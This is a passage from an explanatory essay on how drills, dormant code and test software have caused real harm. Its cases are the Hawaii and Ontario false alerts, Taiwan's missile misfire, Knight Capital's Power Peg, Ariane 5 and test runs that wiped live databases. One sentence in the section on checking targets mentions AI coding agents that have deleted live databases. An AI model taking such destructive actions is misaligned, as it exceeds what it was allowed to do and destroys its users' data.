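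At the end of January, Wiley said the FCC could not judge whether this was true, because the officer refused to speak to its investigators. By April the FCC had accepted it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the conclusion that the main human error was "a failure to hear and/or properly understand" that this was a test.

That is probably right, though much of the evidence comes from the officer, who had the most to explain. The officer recalled the recording's wording correctly, but this shows only that the officer heard the sentence, which was audible to everyone in the room. Better support comes from colleagues, who told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. However, the other officers clearly heard "exercise" at both the start and the end of the recording. The officer's later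 behavior fits either account, since the officer sat without responding when a supervisor ordered the alert cancelled, and a colleague took over the mouse.

Investigators also differ about where the misleading sentence "This is not a drill" came from. Wiley says the midnight supervisor departed from the drill script. Oliveira says the supervisor recorded a script from the checklist manual, and recommends removing the sentence from the version used for practice. If Oliveira is right, a more careful supervisor following the manual could have played the same words.

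The two explanations call for different remedies.

| Safeguard | If the officer meant to send a test | If the officer believed the attack was real |
|---|---|---|
| Separate screens for test and live alerts | Makes the wrong click less likely | The officer goes to the live screen on purpose |
| A prompt that names the live alert | Gives the officer a chance to notice | The officer confirms it |
| A clearer drill message | Makes no difference | Makes the false belief less likely |
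| A second officer who must agree | May notice the wrong choice | Stops the alert if the second officer knows it is a drill |

Hawaii's software had a weak version of the first two safeguards. Officers sent test and live alerts from the same interface, with the same login. The confirmation prompt was worded the same for both, so it didn't show which mode the officer was in, and someone who has clicked yes in every drill will probably click yes again. Oliveira proposed having officers confirm that they wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would have protected better against slips, but an officer who thought a missile was on its way would still have confirmed the alert.

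### What a second person adds

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators on behalf of the FCC that a second warning officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one officer thought the attack was real. This is convincing for that morning, but a second sign-off helps only if the second officer is able to recognise the mistake. Suppose each officer has a one in 100 chance of mistaking a drill for an attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one drill in 10,000. Errors caused by a badly worded recording will tend to affect both officers at once, which moves the rate back towards one in 100. If the supervisor had left out the word "exercise" altogether, a second sign-off might have done little to prevent the alert.

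Getting a second approval also takes time during a real attack, when people may have only minutes to find shelter, and it requires the second person to be there. Oliveira recommended that the software require a supervisor's password before sending an alert. The day supervisor was out of the room on 13 January, so this rule, meant to stop false alerts, could have delayed a real one. Accepting approval from any two qualified officers on duty would reduce this risk.

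Hawaii chose a rule requiring two officers to sign in and validate every transmission. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, notes that the rule covers tests as well as live alerts. Including tests matters if people rather than software enforce the rule, because an officer about to send a live alert by accident thinks it is a test, and would not call a colleague over if only live alerts needed one.

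The final report, the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018), concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. The FCC's recommendations went to alerting agencies throughout the country:

- They should run regular internal tests in a closed environment, such as FEMA's test laboratory, where a message cannot reach the public.
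- More than one qualified person should check an alert that will affect a large share of the population.
- Alerting software should separate live from test and make the difference clear in its prompts.
- Agencies should have a written procedure for false alerts, and should send the correction over the same systems that carried the alert.

The FCC wanted future missile tests in Hawaii to leave out the words "This is not a drill", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

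Hawaii had already made some of these changes. Besides the two-officer rule, it wrote a template for correcting false alerts, required that supervisors be told of every drill in advance, and asked its software supplier to separate the test environment from the live one. It added an all-clear to the alert menu on 24 January. It also suspended missile drills, which may never have returned in their old form. By December 2019 the state had shelved its missile warning programme and had no specific protocol for such an alert, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 40 (2018)* (2019). The new safeguards were therefore tested little, if at all, in the kind of drill that had prompted them.

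### An alert meant for the training system

Ontario's false nuclear alert of 12 January 2020 was a much clearer mode error. At 7:23 a.m., people across the province received an emergency alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto. An Ontario government inquiry found that a duty officer in the provincial operations centre had meant to send a practice alert on the training system. Nobody had told the officer of any emergency, and the officer recognized the error at once.

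The practice alert was part of a routine at every shift change. A duty officer logged in to the live alerting system to check that access worked, and logged out. The officer then logged in to the training system, wrote a message or loaded a template, and sent it. On 12 January the officer logged in to the live system, mistakenly believed they had switched to the training system, and carried on with the routine.

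Little on the screen would have corrected that belief. The training and live systems took the same login and could be open together on one device. They differed mainly in font, background colour and the words "training" and "live". Both offered the same templates, with no label to mark a practice message. The centre kept templates only for nuclear emergencies, so an officer who used one to save time on a practice message had to load a nuclear emergency alert.

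Ontario had a better confirmation process than Hawaii. The prompts on its live system warned that a live alert would follow, and it had a final confirmation prompt that the training system lacked. The officer also had to enter the password again. The alert still went out. Someone who clicks through a series of prompts in every practice session may not read them closely, and entering a password that works on both systems doesn't show which one is open. The case shows that a distinct prompt can fail to prevent the error it is meant to catch. Such prompts may still work in other cases, since an officer who reads the warning and backs out leaves no false alert to investigate.

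Frequent practice also creates more chances for error, about 730 a year for a routine performed twice a day. If officers confused the two systems once in 5,000 attempts and nothing else caught the error, the province would get a false alert about every seven years. Fatigue and inexperience may have made a mistake more likely on 12 January. The officer had been in the job for about two months and was working a seventh consecutive day and a third consecutive 12-hour shift.

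Staff generally understood that a supervisor should approve a real alert, but the software did not require approval. An officer who believes the training system is open has no reason to ask for approval, so this understanding could not have helped.

The correction took 108 minutes. Ontario had a written procedure for ending an alert sent in error, but no template to go with it, and nobody consulted the procedure that morning. Supervisors phoned and texted one another about whether to send a second alert. Pelmorex, the company that runs the alerting system, advised against it and later argued that a second intrusive alert would undermine public trust. Senior officials also heard about a brief loss of power at the plant during the night, which was unrelated but made them less sure that nothing had happened. Hawaii had no such procedure and sent its correction in about a third of the time, so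 a procedure that staff have not practised may be of little use.

Ontario trainees had brought up the Hawaii alert during their course in November 2019, but the instructors gave no specific guidance on preventing a similar one.

After the alert, the operations centre required two officers to carry out the routine, marked every practice message as a test and introduced separate logins for the training and live systems. The separate logins make the password step more useful, because an officer who mistakes the live system for the training system will enter the training password, which the live system should reject. The province also said it would ask for two-person verification of all live alerts.

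### A missile console in combat mode

On 1 July 2016 a Taiwanese navy corvette was in port in Kaohsiung, preparing for an annual readiness examination. At 8:15 a.m. a petty officer practising the launch procedure fired a live Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. About two minutes later the missile hit a fishing boat near the Penghu islands, killing the captain and injuring three others.

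Taiwan's defence ministry said the next day that the sailor had chosen the wrong operating mode (Liberty Times, 2016). The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, later gave a different account in its impeachment document, the *彈劾案文*. The chief petty officer in charge of missile fire control, Chen Ming-hsiu, had put the console in combat mode to test the firing circuits. He left it in that mode and told Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun to enter two simulated targets and wait for the examiners. Kao went on to practise a launch without noticing that the console was still in combat mode.

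Combat mode had a proper use in testing. The crew could replace a missile in the firing circuit with a simulator, called a test and training set, and the console would run a full launch sequence without firing anything. Safety in that mode depended on what the crew had connected. A missile also needed a special safety connector, and the instructions at the console prohibited attaching one to a live missile unless the crew intended to fire it.

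The ship had two simulators and two live missiles in its launchers that morning. Chen thought the examination required the whole system to be ready, so he had a sailor attach connectors to all four. When a display panel developed a fault, the sailor took the connectors off and left them in the radar room. Kao found them there and put them back on. After the crew replaced the panel, Chen tested the circuits, then left the operations room for five to seven minutes to report that the repair was finished and get a drink of water.

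Kao selected an attack with two missiles, and the console automatically assigned number 1, a simulator, and number 3, a live missile. The screen showed number 3 as live and ready for launch. Kao pressed the launch key and then the confirmation key.

A second person should have been present. The Control Yuan's *調查報告* (investigation report) says the maintenance instructions required two people for these tests and training mode for one of the tests. It also traces Chen's false belief about the connectors to the examination. The scoring sheet used until 2013 specified simulators and training mode, but later versions left out training mode and were unclear about live missiles. In earlier examinations, crews on at least two of the squadron's twelve ships of this class had attached connectors to live missiles, and the examiners had not corrected them, so crews could reasonably have taken a passing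 mark as approval.

Kao had slept for about four hours. On 26 July, the navy issued a drill manual for simulated launches from ships of this class. This was more than three weeks after the accident and almost six years after the navy began fitting the ships with the missile. The Liberty Times reported that a court sentenced Kao to 18 months in prison and Chen to two years.

The console also restarted in the last mode used. The Control Yuan lists this as a hazard, but a console that always started in training mode would not have prevented this launch, because Chen selected combat mode himself after the repair. A console that returned to training mode after a few minutes without a command might have prevented it, but could also leave a crew under attack unable to fire its missiles.

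### Three routes to the same click

All three operators were following a practice routine that was one choice or setting away from the real action. Each completed a confirmation step, and none needed a second person's approval. Two of the accidents happened at a shift change, and in Hawaii and Taiwan the person who should have been supervising was out of the room.

Their beliefs differed, though. If the FCC is right, the officer in Hawaii thought the emergency was real and chose the matching mode, so this was not a mode error. The remedy had to come from a clearer drill message or a better-informed colleague. The officer in Ontario knew it was practice but was on the wrong system, an error that separate logins can catch. Kao also knew it was practice, but someone else had set up his console. A separate login would have done little for him if Chen had already logged in to combat mode, but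 unplugging the live missiles would have prevented a launch in either mode.

Hawaii and Ontario were slow to correct their alerts, but they could still send a second message telling people they were safe. In Kao's case, cancelling the procedure could no longer have any effect, because the missile had already left the launcher when Kao pressed the button.

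## Dormant code that runs live

In Hawaii, Ontario and Taiwan, a person at a console sent the alert or fired the missile. Dormant code can run live without anyone choosing to start it. It may be a feature that a company has retired, or a routine that engineers used to test equipment before putting it into service. Staff can start it by accident even when they follow every rule about modes and labels.

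### Dead code and deactivated code

DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, has precise terms for code that does not run. Regulators accept the standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly.

In DO-178C, dead code is code left behind by a development error. It corresponds to no requirement and cannot run in any configuration in which the aircraft operates. An example is a line placed after an instruction that always exits the routine. Deactivated code corresponds to a requirement, but designers intend it never to run, or to run only in some configurations. For example, two versions of an aircraft might use the same software, with one connector pin turning on the functions for an extra fuel tank.

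Developers have to remove dead code, then analyse the effects and decide which tests to repeat. They may keep deactivated code, but they have to show by analysis and testing that nothing can start it by accident. They also have to test it in any configurations that use it.

To find dormant code, developers run tests based on the requirements and record which parts of the program execute. If a part never executes, someone has to explain why. The tests may be incomplete or a requirement may be missing. If neither is the case, the code is probably dead or deactivated.

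An edit elsewhere in the program can open a path to dead code, and a wrong setting can turn on deactivated code, even if nobody changes the code itself. DO-178C did not apply to the trading firm or the space missions below, but its terms are useful for comparing them.

### Power Peg loses its counter

Knight Capital Americas, a broker-dealer in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The main source on its accident of 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

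The accident happened in SMARS, the router that sent many of Knight's orders to the market. For each "parent" order it received from another part of Knight's systems, SMARS sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available.

Power Peg was one of the router's functions. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares that the venues had traded for each parent order. If the parent order was for *Q* shares and the venues had so far traded *F*, the rule was in effect:

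> Send another child order only while *F* < *Q*.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers that handled live orders. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter in Power Peg. Nobody noticed, because Knight no longer used Power Peg and did not retest it.

The change made the leftover code much more dangerous. If a stray command had started Power Peg in 2004, Knight would have traded through an obsolete function, but that function would still have stopped when an order was full. After 2005, it would have kept trading past that point.

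Power Peg was closer to deactivated code than to dead code, because the router could still call it. Each order carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting, and Power Peg did nothing unless the flag was set to yes.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for individual investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code to handle these orders, intending it to replace Power Peg in the router, and reused Power Peg's flag to turn it on. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server before the first flagged order arrived.

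From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required a check. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg.

### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the router splits the order into child orders of 100. The sizes are invented, but the steps follow the SEC's description.

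| Step | Updated server | Missed server |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives with the flag set to yes | The flag starts the new retail code | The flag starts Power Peg |
| Venues execute five child orders | The customer has 500 shares | The customer has 500 shares |
| The order is now full | The router stops | Another part of Knight's system registers that the order is full, but the router does not receive this information |
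| Afterwards | Nothing more goes to the market | The router sends a sixth child order, then a seventh, and keeps going |

The customer's order looks the same on both servers until it is filled, so a quick test of the missed server that checked only whether an order was filled would have passed.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

Some customers had sent orders for the new program to trade before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system responded to these orders by emailing a group of staff about a router error, which it described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 such emails by 9:30.

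The SEC says that Knight had not designed the 97 emails as alerts and that staff "generally did not review them" on arrival. Popular accounts are less careful and treat them as unread warnings. The SEC also says, correctly, that a procedure for monitoring the messages could have prevented the accident, but the emails' wording would not have helped much. Knight wanted Power Peg disabled, so someone reading the word "disabled" would have had to wonder why a function retired nine years earlier had come up at all.

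Once the market opened, the router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. These led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7% of their combined value.

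In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account holding it collected unmatched trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight also lacked a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have caught the runaway orders whatever their cause.

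Knight's technology staff then tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly, perhaps suspecting it because it was the most recent change. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to yes, so the flag now started Power Peg on those seven servers as well as on the one where the fault began.

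Rolling back is a standard response to a bad release, and it usually works if every change is reversed together. At Knight, the flag's new meaning depended both on the router and on whatever set the flag in the incoming orders. Uninstalling the code reversed only the router's part. Taking the eighth server out of use would have stopped the original fault, but staff would have had to know which server it was. Disconnecting the whole router required no diagnosis. The SEC faults Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do that.

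The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The case was the SEC's first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The claim that Power Peg was a test program

The SEC's order does not support retellings that describe Power Peg as a test program that ended up running in the live market. It calls Power Peg "functionality" that Knight had used and then discontinued, and it describes a counter that tracked executed shares, which sounds like ordinary trading. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, likewise refers only to discontinued code. The order does not explain what Power Peg was for, so it does not rule out a use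 in testing, but that claim would need another source.

Retellings of the case change some details. Even the SEC's press release says the router sent more than 4 million orders, whereas the SEC's administrative order counts 4 million executions and mentions only "millions" of orders.

If Power Peg was an ordinary trading function, the events of 1 August included no test activity, and the accident was a failure to separate retired code from live code. It is still relevant to testing, because a test routine left on a live server could start in the same way.

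Test data had leaked into Knight's live trading ten months earlier, in October 2011. Knight used the data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using it to generate automatic price quotes when trading began on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours and making it stop quoting after a trade. It also added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. The SEC criticises these repairs as too narrow because Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The criticism benefits from hindsight, and the two faults had little in common technically. Still, unlike these repairs, a general review of how bad orders could reach the market might have led Knight to the router.

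### A ground-test routine on the way to Mars

The loss of Phobos 1 may be a clearer case of test code running live. The Soviet Union launched the spacecraft on 7 July 1988 to study Mars and its moon Phobos. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), on 29 August controllers meant to send a routine command to switch on a gamma-ray instrument. Because of a programming error, they sent one that turned off the system controlling the spacecraft's orientation. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun and the spacecraft lost power. It did not answer at the next scheduled contact on 2 September, and in November the Soviets stopped trying to reach it.

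According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission*, ground control was moving from Crimea to a centre near Moscow, so controllers sent a large set of commands to cover the break in communications. A digit was missing somewhere in the code, and nobody caught the error. The rules required a trial on the ground first, but the prototype used for such trials was out of operation.

Some accounts, which RussianSpaceWeb reports without endorsing, add that the faulty command started a program in the spacecraft's read-only memory that engineers had used to test the orientation system before launch and had not had time to erase. The program ended by switching the orientation system off, which was harmless on the ground but fatal to the spacecraft in flight.

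This story is plausible but not well established. NASA does not mention a test routine. The Space Review, an online magazine, comes closer, describing the shutdown as something engineers would do only during ground testing. The Planetary Report (1989), published within months of the loss, attributes it to "a subtle combination of system design faults and operator errors". The missing-digit and test-routine explanations could both be right, since omitting a digit could have turned the instrument's command into the one that started the routine.

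If the routine did run, the memory that held it is the kind of shared location Rushby warned about in his rule, because test engineers had written to it and the live spacecraft could read it. The spacecraft also had too little protection against harmful commands, according to RussianSpaceWeb and The Space Review. A check that blocked any command to turn off the orientation system in flight could have saved the mission, whether or not the command came from an old test.

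### An alignment function that kept running

Ariane 5, a new European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996), attributes the failure to software for a feature that the rocket did not need.

The rocket had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one of them a backup. Before lift-off, each unit ran an alignment function that worked out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumes the rocket is standing still, so it serves no purpose in flight, but the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

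On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this gave the ground equipment time to regain control, and the launch team could restart the countdown quickly. A normal realignment would take at least 45 minutes, and the rocket might miss its launch window. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, although Ladkin, a specialist in computer safety, notes that nobody knew this when engineers wrote the unit's requirements.

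Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value in the alignment function that depended on this speed became too large for a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same within a tenth of a second because it ran the same software.

The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The alignment function had about ten seconds left on its timer. A similar error occurred in 1980, when displays showed NORAD's line-check messages as an attack.

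The specification kept the alignment function running, so it was not dead, deactivated or strictly dormant code, and a search for code that never runs would have missed it. The function had run the same way on Ariane 4, which never gained enough horizontal speed in the first 40 seconds to cause trouble.

### Deleting unused code

Deleting dormant code seems the obvious remedy, since code that is not on the machine cannot run. The Lions report recommends something similar for Ariane, which is to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to let no software function run in flight "unless it is needed". The SEC does not require deletion, but it faults Knight for leaving Power Peg on its servers without safeguards and suggests that a rule requiring a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter.

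Engineers also have reasons to leave old code alone. Deleting it changes a working system, and other parts of the program may depend on it in ways that nobody remembers. Knight wanted Power Peg's counter for another application, so deleting the whole function after 2005 without checking might have broken something in use. Removing code can also alter a program's timing or memory layout, which may matter on a rocket. Lions presumes that the Ariane engineers kept the alignment feature because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

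Unchanged code can still behave differently when other code or operating conditions change, which weakens that argument. At Knight, engineers moved the counter that Power Peg depended on. On Ariane, the software stayed practically the same, but the rocket flew a different path. In both cases, a good record under the old conditions was little evidence of how the code would behave under the new ones.

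A rough calculation helps to compare the risks. Let *r* be the chance in any one year that the dormant code runs, *H* the harm if it does, and *n* the number of years it would otherwise stay in the system. Let *D* be the whole expected cost of deleting it, including retesting and the chance of breaking something else. Deletion is worthwhile when

> *n* × *r* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose a firm in Knight's position puts *r* at 1 in 1,000 and *H* at $1 million. Keeping the code for nine years has an expected cost of about $9,000, and almost any careful deletion would cost more. If *H* is instead $460 million, Knight's actual loss, the expected cost is about $4.1 million. The lower figure for *H* might have been reasonable in 2003, when the counter still worked, but the change in 2005 made it far too low. So a decision to keep old code needs to be reviewed whenever somebody edits the code around it.

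Engineers can choose when to delete dormant code and can watch the system closely afterwards. If they keep the code, a stray command could start it at any time.

Knight's accident is a weak argument against deleting dormant code, even though it happened while the firm was trying to delete Power Peg. The danger came from deleting the function and reusing its flag in the same release, which meant that a mistake in the deletion took effect on the first day of trading. If Knight had only deleted the code, the missed server would have done no harm, because no order would have carried the flag. Knight could have removed Power Peg first, confirmed that it was gone from all eight servers, and only then reused the flag.

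Better still, Knight could have given the new code its own flag. The eighth server might then have rejected the new orders or handled them normally, but they would not have started Power Peg. This was probably the easiest precaution, unless the order format had no room for another flag.

Other remedies would have worked differently in the three cases.

| Remedy | Power Peg | The reported test routine on Phobos 1 | Ariane's alignment function |
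|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the code | Prevents the accident if the deletion reaches every server | Prevents the routine from running | Not possible as a whole, because the rocket needs alignment before lift-off |
| Keep the code but block it | Works until somebody reuses or removes the block | Works if the spacecraft refuses the command in flight | Works if the function stops at lift-off |
| Retest the code when conditions change | Could have revealed the missing counter | Little help, because the routine did what its designers intended | Would have revealed the failure if the test used Ariane 5's flight path |

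Retesting is least useful for old test routines, because they can do harm in live operation while working as designed. A routine that turns off a spacecraft's orientation control at the end of a ground test would pass every functional test. Power Peg and the alignment function, by contrast, malfunctioned, so a suitable test could have caught the faults.

Engineers need a test routine until the last test is over, though, so deleting it makes the software that flies slightly different from the software they tested. They then have to repeat some of the tests without the routine or accept a small untested change just before launch. If there is no time to retest, or if crews will need the routine again for maintenance, blocking it is better. The block should depend on something that a mistyped command cannot alter, such as a plug that technicians remove before launch.

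## Test software connected to live systems

A safety plug that technicians remove before launch limits what the equipment can do while it is in place, so it is a safeguard against any command. Test software often has no similar barrier between it and the live system. If it has a live connection, it will still have real effects even when engineers start it on purpose, label it correctly and intend it to change nothing.

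Test software may be connected to a live system by a password and address that let it send commands to that system. It may use the same route or data store as live operation, or run on a machine that is doing live work at the same time.

### Tests that erased live databases

In November 2010 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, destroyed its live database by running tests on it. An engineer was upgrading the continuous integration system, which automatically tests programmers' changes. According to GitHub's *Today's Outage*, a configuration error made the system run against the production (live) environment instead of the test environment.

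Each test run began by destroying and recreating the database, so that every run started from the same clean state. This is good practice on a test database. In November 2010 the test software worked as designed, but one wrong setting made it erase a live database instead.

GitHub began restoring the data from its latest backup, but a large table of users' recent activity slowed the work so much that staff postponed restoring it. Many users found their dashboards blank. GitHub also warned that it might have lost some changes made after the backup, such as updates to the status of proposed code.

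On 13 March 2018, at 12:04 UTC, a query emptied every table in the production database of Travis CI, a company that runs automated tests for other programmers, according to the company's incident report, as quoted by SRE Weekly. *A List of Post-mortems!*, danluu's collection of such reports, says an accidental environment variable had made tests empty the live database.

An environment variable is a named setting that a program inherits from the session that starts it. The person running the tests doesn't have to type it and may not see it, so a value set for another job can still apply. Developers often put a database's address, user name and password together in one variable. If that variable holds the details of the live database, the tests can both find the database and log in to it. If the password were stored separately and worked only on the test database, the same mistake would probably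 produce an error message.

InCommon runs a service that lets people at American universities and research organisations use their own institution's login on other sites. InCommon (2018) reported that during a routine upgrade in June 2018, a configuration error in its live application caused a test command to empty the production database. The service was down or degraded for 19 hours and 15 minutes, partly because the first restoration missed some tables and staff did not discover this until the next morning.

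InCommon's latest backup was a day old. Staff could identify 13 newer entries because the organisation had published them elsewhere, and they reapplied the critical ones by hand. The organisation had not published changes to passwords and user roles, so staff restored those as best they could.

Testing a backup procedure can also damage a live system. In March 2019 an engineer at the University of Cambridge was testing a procedure for restoring the university's code-hosting site after a disaster. The engineer had accidentally changed the procedure's default target from "test" to "production", so it copied an old backup over the live site. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) reports a loss of about 22 hours of data.

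An unrelated surge in load was slowing the site, so staff blamed it for the first error pages. They then took about an hour to discover that they had a more recent backup. They thought users would have started repairing their projects by then, and restoring the backup would have overwritten the repairs. The university instead put the recovered data on a parallel site and let users copy back what they needed.

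### Checking the target

Cambridge removed the default target and now makes the operator type the name of the site to restore. If that name differs from the one given at the start, the procedure stops. This is a better check than Hawaii's yes-or-no prompt, because an operator who thinks the target is the test site will type the test site's name, which won't match. It won't catch the mistake if the operator copies the name from the screen without thinking.

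When tests run automatically, nobody is there to type a name, so the software has to check the target itself. DatabaseCleaner, a tool that empties databases between tests, added such a check within weeks of the Travis CI accident, though the timing alone does not prove a connection. The check, in *safeguard.rb*, raises an error if the database's address is on another machine or the environment setting is "production".

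Both conditions depend on settings, and a wrong setting was the original problem. Rails, a framework for building websites, checks the database instead. BigBinary's *Rails 5 prevents destructive action on production database* explains that developers had been copying live settings to their own computers to investigate faults, then forgetting about them and wiping live data. Rails 5 stores the environment's name in a small table inside each database. Before running tests, it reads this name and stops if it is on a list of protected environments, according to *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*.

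The Rails check reads a label stored in the database itself, so tests given the live database's address by mistake will find the label "production" and stop. The label has to stay accurate, however. If developers copy the live database to a test machine, the copy will be labelled "production" until somebody changes it. Any program that doesn't perform the check can also still delete the data if it has the same password.

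After its 2010 accident, GitHub planned to make the live machines unreachable from the test machine. This network separation does not depend on the test software checking anything. It matters more when the software chooses its own commands, as with the AI coding agents that have deleted live databases.

### Test orders in a live market

On 13 September 2010, CME Group, which runs the world's largest futures exchange, accidentally sent test orders to live energy and metals futures markets. It said the next day that for six minutes, starting at 2:38 p.m. Chicago time, the orders had gone to Globex, its electronic trading platform, instead of a quality assurance environment.

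CME would not say how many orders it had sent or how many had led to trades. Weitzman and Meyer (2010), in *CME mistakenly places test orders for trading*, cite a person familiar with the matter who put the number of orders in the tens of thousands. That is more than 50 orders a second. CME said the orders had no effect on prices, but brokers reported anomalies. Outsiders had little way to judge who was right without knowing the number of trades.

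The cause is also unclear. CME had not determined whether a person or a computer was at fault, according to *Mystery Solved, but Questions Remain* (2010), a blog post by the software company Progress about the press reports. Somebody may have chosen the wrong destination, or the test system may have sent correctly addressed orders to the wrong place.

An exchange can delete a test order that is still waiting for a match. Once the order has matched, a real trader is on the other side and may already have made further trades that depend on it. CME said it would handle the transactions under its rule on "phantom orders". Its rules on erroneous trades also referred to a "no-bust" range, which CME Group's *Revisions to Rules 587, 588 and 622* (2010) renamed the "non-reviewable" range that December. Exchanges use such ranges to let trades stand if their prices were close to the market's, so an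 erroneous trade at a normal price can become permanent.

CME also deliberately runs some tests in the live environment, at weekends when the markets are closed. It tells clients to disconnect by 5 p.m. on Friday to avoid receiving test data, and to disregard any trades or prices that the tests generate. The schedule separates tests from trading, but it relies on every client to disconnect or discard the data. One of Knight's desks failed to do this after the firm's own weekend exercise in 2011.

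### Test ballots in a real count

Test data entered the live market at CME, while a live count in New York City in June 2021 included test data that had been left in place.

New York City held its Democratic primary for mayor on 22 June 2021, using ranked-choice voting. Voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the one in last place and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice until one candidate has a majority. Before the election, staff had loaded images of test ballots into the election management system. Connecticut Public's *The 'Human Error' That's Snarling The New York City Mayor's Race* (2021) reports that staff didn't remove these images before they started counting the real votes.

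The Board of Elections released the first ranked-choice results on 29 June with about 135,000 test ballots included. Krieg, Cohen and Levy report in *NYC Board of Elections throws mayoral primary into chaos* that these results cut Eric Adams's lead over Kathryn Garcia to two percentage points. Two per cent of all the votes in the faulty count is about 19,000, so the test ballots outnumbered the apparent lead by about seven to one. Extra ballots in a ranked-choice count can also change the order in which candidates drop out, which affects where real votes go next.

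Adams's campaign noticed that the total was too high. The new results had 941,832 votes, compared with 799,827 on primary day, according to New York Post figures quoted in *NYC mayoral primary thrown into disarray*. The difference is 142,005, about 7,000 more than the board's rounded number of test ballots. The extra 7,000 may have an innocent explanation, such as the two totals covering different sets of ballots.

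The Week's *New York elections board says mayoral vote 'discrepancy' was 135,000 extra 'dummy'* reports that the board explained the discrepancy and withdrew the results at 10:30 that night. Staff removed the test images and began counting again on 30 June. According to the civic group Citizens Union (2021), the board had published corrected figures and apologised by 1 July. The group called the error "the latest in a long line of fiascos".

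The correction was quick and fairly easy because the real ballots were intact and the results were only preliminary. The error was noticed partly by luck. Anyone who remembered the primary-day total could see that the new count had 135,000 extra votes, but 1,000 leftover test ballots might have gone unnoticed and could still decide a very close race.

A simple comparison would have caught either number before publication:

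> records in the count = ballots that voters cast.

If the two sides differ and nobody can explain why, officials should hold back the result. The comparison can reveal a problem even if nobody knows that test ballots caused it. Knight lacked a similar check between the orders entering its router and those leaving it. The comparison could miss an error in which test ballots replaced an equal number of real ones, so officials would also need a way to identify test records.

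Taking away the test software's access on election day would not have helped in New York, since the test was over and its data was already in the system. Rushby's rule about storage locations still applies, because the live count read from a location where a test had written.

### A firewall rule that blocked nothing

Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 involved a firewall rule running in a test mode, rather than test data in a live count or a command sent to the wrong machine. Cloudflare delivers websites' pages to visitors and filters out attacks. Its web application firewall compares each request with thousands of rules that describe malicious traffic. Engineers try out a new rule in "simulate" mode, a form of shadow mode in which the firewall applies the rule to real requests and logs any matches but blocks nothing. This lets them find out how often the rule would block innocent visitors.

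*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how an engineer released a rule in this mode. At 13:42 UTC, Cloudflare's systems began sending it to every machine in more than 180 cities, which normally takes a few seconds. The first alert came three minutes later. The rule had used up the processing capacity for web traffic across the whole network, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to Cloudflare's first account of the incident.

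The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. Part of the pattern in effect told the program to look for any characters, followed by any characters, followed by an equals sign. The program could divide a piece of text between the two "any characters" parts in many ways. Each time a division failed, it went back and tried another, a process called backtracking.

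Graham-Cumming counts the steps for a simplified pattern. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, "x=xx" takes 33, and "x=xxx" takes 45. With 20 x's after the equals sign, it takes 555. For *n* x's after the sign, all four counts fit the formula

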